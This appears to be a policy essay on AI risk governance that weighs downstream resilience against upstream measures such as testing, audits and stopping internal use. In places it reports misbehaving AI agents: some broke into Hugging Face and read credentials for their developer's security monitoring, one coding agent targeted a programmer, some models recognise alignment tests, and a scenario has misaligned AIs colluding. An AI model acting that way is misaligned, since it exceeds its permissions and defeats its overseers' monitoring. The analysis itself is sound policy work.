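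Successful defences also tend to weaken the case for funding the next ones, because voters and managers see the expense but not the disaster it prevented. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the October alarm had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

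## Where a resilience-first strategy leaves catastrophic risks unaddressed

PHP's defenders faced a flaw that they could fix and that attackers found hard to exploit. A government that relies mainly on resilience needs defences that also work when conditions are less favourable, for example against an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the best-known case for relying on resilience. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the primary defences against misuse must be downstream of the model, in the places where attackers try to do harm. One of their examples is phishing, in which an email tricks an employee into giving up a password. An attacker might ask a model to write a persuasive message, but so might a marketing department, and the model has no information that distinguishes the two. Email filters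 and browser warnings can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They think the same defences would protect against *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that act against the intent of their developer or user. A well-defended power grid resists an intruder whether it is a criminal or a runaway program. This is an advantage because defenders don't have to predict who or what will attack them.

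There is little evidence yet on how well such defences work against AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many resilience measures for AI were at an early stage or had no systematic evaluation. Spending was also low. The UK's AI Security Institute had set aside up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had pledged $500 billion over four years. More money would close some, but not all, of the gaps in a resilience-first strategy.

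### When attack is cheaper than defence

The *offence-defence balance* compares what attackers and defenders must each invest to win, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). In biology, published assessments mostly find that attackers have the advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that a single engineered pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had an effective defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that also found an advantage for attackers and suggested that AI might increase it.

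Attackers have an advantage partly because they have no safety standard to meet, whereas a vaccine maker has to show that its product won't injure healthy people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* adds that an attacker can choose one of many possible weapons, while defenders must be ready for all of them. If there are 200 plausible weapons and a countermeasure for each costs $500 million, full preparation costs $100 billion. If AI halves the cost of each countermeasure but doubles the number of weapons, the total is still $100 billion.

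Having a better model may not be enough for defenders either. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

Some of the disadvantage is commercial. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* (Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby, 2026) explains that drug companies plan around known diseases and steady demand, and biological threats offer neither. American government programmes have tried to compensate by sharing the companies' risk. Adalja and colleagues also see AI as a powerful way to speed up the development of countermeasures.

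Faster work could matter enormously. Imagine a pathogen that has infected 100 people, with the number doubling every week. Health officials detect it after four weeks, when there are 1,600 cases. A countermeasure stops the spread as soon as it is ready:

| Response after detection | People infected when the countermeasure is ready |
|---|---|
| Countermeasure takes 16 weeks | 105 million |
| Countermeasure takes 8 weeks | 410,000 |
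| Countermeasure takes 16 weeks, but distancing slows doubling to every two weeks | 410,000 |
| Countermeasure takes 8 weeks, with the same distancing | 26,000 |

These invented numbers support Kapoor and Narayanan's case for spending on defence. Early detection, distancing and protective equipment also help against a pathogen nobody anticipated. But every row holds only if people follow the rules and a countermeasure exists, and there is still no vaccine against HIV after 40 years of research.

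Kapoor and Narayanan's main reply is that an attacker must get through several steps before an epidemic begins. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their response to Derek Thompson at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists obtaining materials, gaining access to specialised equipment and having practical know-how. Screening and access controls can act on the first two whether or not the attacker used AI. The third is a less reliable barrier because 2026 models have begun to supply that know-how. Their first essay treats bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about weapons is already online. That argument was stronger when models gave novices bad laboratory advice.

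### When the danger begins inside the developer

Downstream defences protect hospitals, banks and laboratories. They don't cover the developer's own computers, where a new model does its first work.

This matters less if harm comes mainly from deployment and deployment is slow, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

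The AI Futures Project thinks that Kapoor and Narayanan judged the speed of adoption by its most cautious users. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of those steps. The group cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also doubts that companies are as careful as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. After an untested update, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

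These figures show that many people have tried AI, but not how much they rely on it. A doctor who consults a chatbot once a month counts the same as one who consults it for every patient. So for jobs or medical errors, the figures don't refute the view that diffusion takes decades.

The argument is much stronger for the adopters the group considers most important: AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company is lightly regulated, knows how to use its own models and can start using them the day training ends. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow diffusion doesn't cover it.

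OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. Parekh writes that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI knew about the attack, so supporters of resilience can fairly say that the downstream defence worked. But Hugging Face could respond only once the agents were on its servers, and an organisation that is not a technology company, such as a school, might not have noticed them.

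Outsiders have even less to respond to if a company's research speeds up in secret. A hospital or a vaccine maker can't prepare for an ability it has never heard of. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agree that rapid, secret gains in capability are dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

They differ on how likely this is. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI research to remain limited by things that better models can't supply, such as data from real use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues report early results from a project testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. However, AI can speed up research a great deal without writing a whole paper, and it seems to be doing so already, since METR estimates that Anthropic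 is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests because they want early warning too.

### Control without alignment

The developer of a misaligned model can still try to *control* it by limiting its access, monitoring its actions and keeping people in charge of important decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as the normal way to manage a machine. They treat deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem, and note that a developer can inspect a model's internal workings, which an ordinary security team can't do with an attacker.

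The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, partly because it gives people time to find something better. But it doesn't expect control to last. To explain why, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing an ordinary person can do will stop Mossad.

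Intelligence agencies have excellent network security, but they also check whether their own employees are spies, because no network is secure enough to make a disloyal employee harmless. The AI Futures Project thinks alignment has the same role for very capable AI as this vetting has for employees.

The camps are closer on today's systems. In their joint essay, they all accept that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence. They recommend treating all AI systems as possibly misaligned and not giving any of them the power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether control will still work once AI is much more capable than people.

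The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. People regained control, but the agents had been able to read credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. A control that a system can switch off offers much less protection than one it can't reach. A control's success against one model is also weak evidence that it will work against a far more capable successor, for the same reason that a clean record of old releases is weak evidence that a new one is safe.

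The resilience strategy therefore depends on a forecast that developers won't build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The joint essay defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan make this forecast, but accept that if it is wrong, their view of AI will have failed or stopped being useful. A government that relies mainly on downstream defence needs them to be right, or needs its officials to notice in time that they were wrong.

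### Harm that nobody can undo

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting before the next one. If a shock kills everyone, or puts an AI system permanently beyond human control, only the first two can help. In the earlier power-grid example, halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage cut the expected loss to an eighth. If nobody can reduce the damage, halving the other two cuts the expected loss only to a quarter.

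Few disasters are irreversible in every respect. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, those deaths would be permanent, but food stocks and working hospitals could still prevent a second wave of deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that a society in better condition after a disaster is more likely to govern itself responsibly and reason well about what happened. Preparing for recovery is therefore worthwhile even when full recovery is impossible, but it can't replace measures that prevent the worst outcome.

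Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the worst outcome, catastrophic misalignment, is a *speculative* risk, meaning one whose true size could be zero and where more research might settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made now could settle whether it will happen.

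The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either.

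The group's other example is covid-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. Some people extrapolated its rapid growth, while others trusted that the world seldom changes so quickly. The second way of thinking is often sound, but here it would have delayed preparation until the virus was everywhere.

The distinction is coherent, because some uncertainties are easier to resolve than others, but it doesn't justify waiting. Astronomers responded to a 2 per cent risk by immediately taking more measurements. The equivalent for misalignment is to examine models while developers are training and using them, which an outside defender can't do. Calling the risk speculative therefore supports inspecting developers, an upstream measure, much more than it supports leaving the problem to the people who protect power grids.

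### The slowest essential defender

A hospital with excellent security can still close because its electricity supplier is less secure. Suppose a city needs 20 organisations to withstand an attack, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. If these chances are independent, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all 20 will be ready. If each organisation's chance were 99 per cent, the chance that all 20 would be ready would rise to 82 per cent, so the last few percentage points at each organisation make a large difference.

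Old equipment is one reason some organisations fall behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades. This can happen because the operator cannot interrupt the service, the software has to work with other old systems, or its maker has gone out of business. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that firms may lack the money and skilled staff to install a defence that works well in theory.

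Attackers can act before resilience measures take effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns of "flash attacks" that compromise a system within minutes, before people can respond.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI helps defenders more than attackers in software, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws before anyone exploits them. They want the government to extend AI-assisted testing, and rewards for people who report flaws, beyond technology companies to schools, hospitals and power grids. That would help, especially if a shared security team did the work for many small organisations. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites the security researcher Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI may help people design safer software but will probably also leave them with more products to defend, and more complex ones.

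The pace of AI research also affects this race. Suppose defenders can adapt to one year's worth of AI progress every year. If the pace of progress doubles and theirs does not, after two years they will be behind by two years' worth of progress at the old pace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work over the next few months on the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, to prepare defenders for the next generation. More staff would speed up that work, but more funding cannot make up for the months defenders have already lost.

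### Defences that fail together

Several defences are much better than one if they fail independently. If an attack has to get past three defences that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent chance of a shock that disables all three at once, such as a flaw in an AI model they all depend on, raises the total to about 2.1 per cent. Halving each defence's own failure rate would then lower the total only to about 2 per cent, so money spent on improving them separately would barely reduce the risk.

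Shared dependence on AI is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how decisions that seem sensible could leave a society vulnerable. People may misjudge what a system will do, accept more risk for better performance, or give it more authority because competitors have done so. Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI Futures Project agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. If operators ignore that advice, they remove one of the main downstream protections against misalignment.

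Failures can also spread between systems that share no software. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. According to Goemans and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute is studying a possible AI version of this problem, in which autonomous agents destabilise financial markets.

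Kapoor and Narayanan cite the danger of relying on one system as an argument against restriction. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They argue that a licensing system that left only a few AI models on the market could create the same weakness, while competition and open models would give defenders more variety.

The AI Futures Project answers that a government can respond to an attack more easily when it deals with fewer actors. Enforcing sanctions against a terrorist group, for example, is simpler with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both arguments are right, because having fewer models makes it easier to supervise them and respond to an attack, but also makes a shared failure worse. A hospital can reduce the harm from a shared failure by keeping a back-up that doesn't use AI, without waiting for the government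 to settle this trade-off.

Variety helps less if every available model is misaligned. The AI Futures Project points out that AI can't shift the balance towards defence if both sides' systems are working against their users. In the worst version of its scenario, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The group accepts that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned. The scenario is a forecast of systems far beyond current ones, and there is no direct evidence that such a deal would happen. Still, the claim that AI helps defenders assumes that the defender's AI works for the defender.

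Resilience also affects whether officials are willing to switch off a dangerous system. Suppose a model that runs hospitals and power grids has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of harm over the next day, an expected loss of $5 billion. Officials will probably leave it running if shutting it down for the day would cost $20 billion, but they have good reason to stop it if hospitals and grids can work without it and the shutdown would cost only $2 billion. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats this ability to operate without the model as a separate form of resilience, and finds it unclear whether existing plans could cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

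### Which gaps money can close

Each gap contains some problems that better-funded defences could fix and some that they couldn't:

| Gap | What downstream spending could fix | What it could not fix | Upstream instrument that could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is cheaper | Late detection, weak demand for vaccines | A fast-spreading agent with no timely cure | Capability tests, with safeguards and limits on releasing weights |
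| Danger inside the developer | Poorly protected outside targets | Dangerous work that outsiders can't see | Monitoring, audits and a power to stop internal use |
| Irreversible harm | Some of the later deaths and disruption | The permanent loss itself | A delay before the irreversible step |
| Slow defenders | Old equipment, lack of security staff | Lack of warning time | Early access for defenders before general release |
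| Shared failure | Missing back-ups, reliance on one supplier | Defensive AI that is itself misaligned | Alignment tests and limits on what AI may control |

The evidence that the upstream instruments would work varies widely in strength. There is reasonably good evidence that test results change what developers release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. There is much less evidence that those safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan call attempts to make models refuse misuse extremely brittle. That criticism applies most strongly to models with published weights. With a hosted model, the developer can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as Anthropic's five biological cases showed.

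*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends testing for dangerous abilities instead of checking a model against a list of known pathogens. This approach is better suited to unfamiliar threats, because a new agent wouldn't be on the list and might have no cure.

The best evidence on dangers that arise inside a developer comes from OpenAI. Its estimate that better monitoring would have given warning of the Hugging Face break-in may be optimistic, but by late September, according to Parekh, the company had paused training for the second time since July. A company can therefore stop training if it decides to. No one has yet tested whether a regulator could force an unwilling company to stop quickly enough.

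Early access has helped defenders repair software, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but a few months won't be enough to replace a hospital's old equipment. The time before release is more useful if somebody has already funded the staff who will use it.

The case for delaying an irreversible step rests mostly on reasoning about option value. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations shows that a developer can hold a model back, but not that the delay prevented a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

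Alignment tests have the weakest support, because recent models are getting better at recognising them. Until tests avoid this problem, keeping AI away from critical controls protects better than a good test score. A legislature could write that limit into the rules for power grids and hospitals without predicting how capable the next model will be.

Technology could also move some problems from the third column into the second. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* describes AI as making it possible to create vaccines, tests and treatments on demand. If people could manufacture and distribute them as quickly, far fewer pathogens would lack a timely cure. But the same article finds that biosecurity has consistently lagged behind biotechnology, so a government shouldn't count on this shift happening soon.

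### What resilience advocates already accept

Kapoor and Narayanan support more upstream measures than the phrase "resilience first" suggests. Their list of resilience measures includes transparency rules and whistleblower protection. In the joint essay with the *AI 2027* group, they also call for independent audits of systems during training as well as at the end, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and governments that can evaluate models themselves. They want information about new capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly.

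These measures would greatly narrow the gap inside the developer. An auditor who examines a model during training can see a danger that a hospital can't. But if the auditor only reports, the company still decides, and the joint essay doesn't say who should be able to overrule it.

Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to Thompson, give three signs that a government measure is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. Blocking the public release of a useful model because criminals might misuse it shows the first two signs. A law that requires a developer to contain its own agents shows at most the first, and since the Hugging Face break-in the harm is no longer purely hypothetical. By this test, a power to stop dangerous internal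 use should be much easier to justify than a ban on releases.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is incomplete. The AI Futures Project would rather act on its best guess than wait for certainty that may come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that help under many assumptions to restrictions that depend on a disputed assumption. Their approach works well when a mistake can be corrected, but for a pathogen or a permanent loss of control, it requires a way to find out early that the optimistic assumption is wrong.

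The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence in time to act. Kapoor and Narayanan have partly answered the first question by accepting that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. The second question is harder for them because the earliest signs of self-improvement would appear inside a few companies.

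*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes in its discussion of open-weight models that preparing society must reinforce, not replace, efforts to govern advanced AI. Few people on either side would object, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend on hospitals before a danger appears, and a legislature has to decide whether anyone may stop a developer once one appears.

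## Linking the instruments when the type of risk is uncertain

A finding from one instrument can trigger another, so the ministry and the legislature don't have to settle everything in advance. Governments can begin with less burdensome measures and move to stronger ones if the evidence justifies them. For this to work, a rule has to state which findings trigger a response, who must be told and what happens next.

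### How one instrument can set off another

A test result can trigger staged access. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital software. A rule could limit the model to defenders until 90 per cent of hospitals have installed a repair. At the pace in the earlier hospital example, that would take about six months. Open-weight models trail by roughly that long in cybersecurity, so the hospitals would only just be in time. The rule would also need a deadline for general release, because holding a model back achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download.

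A rule can require retesting after an incident. Such a rule would have kept OpenAI's agents idle after they caused the July outage until staff had shown that the rebuilt service could contain them. It could also require other developers to check for the same fault, as Anthropic did voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure.

Evidence from use can change a threshold. The developer in the earlier example set its threshold at 35 per cent success, 15 points below the dangerous level, to allow for better tools. If monitoring shows that users' tools add 25 points, the developer should lower the threshold to 25 per cent. A model that passed with a score of 30 per cent would then need stronger safeguards, which the developer can add only if it hasn't published the weights.

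### Criteria for an international response

Some incidents need a response from several countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for recognising them:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military systems?
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights, or a developer losing control? If so, officials escalate it at once, even without confirmed harm.
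4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth comes from EU financial regulation, which requires firms to add up computer failures that have the same cause.

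The team applied the criteria to ten cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | Chinese state-sponsored espionage with Claude; sexualised images of real people made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert: countries should share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
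| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The third criterion would also have helped with the break-in at Hugging Face, because agents reaching the internet without permission arguably counts as a loss of control. Officials could then have escalated the case in May, before anyone outside OpenAI suffered harm.

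The ricin case did not meet the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. This result is worrying because investigators may need months to establish what a model contributed to a weapons plot. Officials could issue an alert in the meantime with little downside, and the framework already allows them to record how confident they are about AI's role.

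The image and chatbot cases show the opposite difficulty, since each event alone was too small to escalate. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. Counting the events in each case together led to escalation, but this took some judgement, because neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm on the team's numerical scale. The test was also small, with only ten cases, and the people who designed the criteria judged them.

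Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a *standing condition* because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of harm would never switch off, so Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks use for fraud. Companies measure the normal level of harm, and officials act when harm rises unusually far above it.

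This is a good way to connect monitoring to stronger measures for harms that grow with use, but the tolerance should cover totals as well as rates. If the number of users grew by half and the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, another 250,000 people would show risk factors each week, and a trigger that used only the rate would miss them. A tolerance can also make existing harm look acceptable. A national benefits system that has always wrongly refused 2 per cent of claims would never set off an alarm designed to detect unusual rises.

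### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

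Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to those standards faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reported that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

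It is less clear what the government asked of the companies. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

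| Step | Type of action | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models for code-breaking ability | Capability-based | Apparently |
| Telling the US government | Capability-based; it started the resilience work | Apparently |
| Withholding methods and tightening security | Capability-based | Apparently, in close consultation with the government |
| Pausing code-breaking research | Capability-based | Disputed |
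| Adding safeguards so that models don't help develop new attacks | Capability-based | Apparently |
| Warning network operators | Resilience | A government decision; mostly advice to those who received it |
| Moving to the newer standards | Resilience | Yes for Anthropic and OpenAI; federal agencies have deadlines |

Without the tests, defenders would probably have kept to their old timetable. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, and until 2030 or 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by mid-2027. Incident reports would have been a poor substitute for the tests, because a spy who decodes an intercepted message leaves no damage for the victim to notice. California's law would probably not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt and no model had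 deceived its developer.

The warning would have been much less useful without the newer standards. Engineers can't replace a weak algorithm until cryptographers have designed and checked another one, which takes years. Secrecy would have given defenders more time, but they could have done little with it without a replacement.

An invented example shows how the two types of action work together. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a hostile group finds the same weakness, and that secrecy about the methods halves this. The table shows the chance that the group finds it before a network has moved to the newer standards:

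| Time the network needs | Methods published carelessly | Methods secret |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13% | 7% |
| 4 years | 62% | 38% |
| 9 years | 89% | 66% |

In this example, finishing in seven months instead of four years helps much more than secrecy. The network is safest with both, but neither protects everything. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decode later, and new standards can't protect a message that somebody has already copied.

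A network that can change algorithms easily is also better prepared for the next discovery. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats this flexibility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

### Where the instruments conflict

Secrecy makes it harder to warn people. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described how the lack of detail led to rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. But the cryptographer Schneier (2026) had explained in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can astonish researchers without letting anyone read real messages. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) worries in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic will produce a rushed migration that takes important systems offline.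 Naming the affected algorithms while withholding the method would help operators decide what to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. That risk may justify waiting a few weeks, but it is a weak reason to stay silent for the years that slower organisations will need to migrate.

Restricting research can also leave defenders worse off. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at important findings. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are right about researchers who report what they find, but that doesn't mean every customer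 should have a model that breaks codes, and both companies are adding safeguards to prevent that.

Open-weight models create a harder conflict. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to a developer, and no company can take the model away, but an attacker gets the same advantages. If either company had published the weights of the model that found the weaknesses, withholding its methods would have achieved little, because others could have used the model to repeat the work. Developers can reduce the conflict by giving defenders hosted access first and publishing the weights after the repairs, but small organisations will then get some useful models late.

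A licence can slow the spread of a capability, but it can also leave fewer companies in the market. A $10 million safety review costs a company that earns $10 billion a year 0.1 per cent of its revenue, but it costs one that earns $50 million 20 per cent. If small developers give up, the danger of a shared failure grows. Governments could charge for reviews in proportion to revenue, though this wouldn't help a small company that can't wait that long for approval.

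Reporting duties can discourage companies from testing, just as they can discourage monitoring, especially if reporting a code-breaking ability to the government may end a company's research on the subject. If the test were compulsory, companies could not skip it to avoid having something to report.

### Two rules for deciding under uncertainty

Kapoor and Narayanan would prioritize measures that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, and research that reduces the uncertainty. The move to post-quantum cryptography is a good example, because the threat from quantum computers already justified it before AI found anything. Supporters of the other rule would also prepare restrictive measures, such as a power to block releases, and activate them when evidence specified beforehand appears.

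In an invented example, AI misuse does 20 units of harm if the danger is mild and 1,000 if it is severe. Resilience costs 5 units and halves the harm. A restriction costs 50 and removes four fifths of the remaining harm. Preparing the restriction costs 2. If the danger is severe, there is a 60 per cent chance that the evidence arrives in time to activate the restriction. If it is mild, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm.

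| Policy | Expected total cost if the danger is mild | If it is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 15 | 505 |
| Resilience, with a restriction now | 57 | 155 |
| Resilience, with a restriction prepared | 21 | 297 |

Resilience passes Kapoor and Narayanan's test because it lowers the total whether the danger is mild or severe. The restriction fails because it is wasteful if the danger is mild. The first rule's main weakness is therefore that it excludes the measure that would do the most good if the danger is severe. In effect, it rejects any measure that would be wasteful on the most optimistic view. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the measures that pass, since even the widely supported move to new cryptography had deadlines as late as 2035.

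In this example, preparing a restriction is the best policy if the chance of a severe danger is between about 3 and 20 per cent. But if timely evidence is only 10 per cent likely, preparation is never the best of the three policies. The second rule therefore depends on the quality of the tests and reports it uses. It works much better for code-breaking, where developers can measure the ability before release, than for a model that hides what it can do.

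Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence now exists. Developers see it first but have a commercial interest in that decision, and the public could not check the forecasts behind Anthropic's November decision about its own research threshold.

An intelligence agency has the expertise but may want to keep a weakness secret so that it can use it. Soghoian would rather have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government, and wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by contrast, accepts that the government should decide who sees what in this field. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA already slows some unreleased models and compared its role to a secret regulatory regime. He approved of the government's handling of the cryptography discoveries, but outsiders can't check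 whether secret decisions follow any stated evidence.

An outside panel would be more independent. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, saw Anthropic's separate research on post-quantum cryptography before publication and could judge it publicly. A panel like this can assess only what companies and governments show it, and it can't order anyone to stop. A law could give the panel's members security clearances and a right to see the evidence, let an accountable official issue orders based on the panel's finding, and make each order expire unless the panel renews that finding.

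The law would also have to specify what happens when the panel disagrees. If the panel splits on whether to publish a model's weights, publication should wait briefly for more tests, because nobody can reverse it. If the panel splits on whether to switch off a benefits system, the system should normally keep running while officials check a sample of its decisions, because the office can still correct a wrong refusal.
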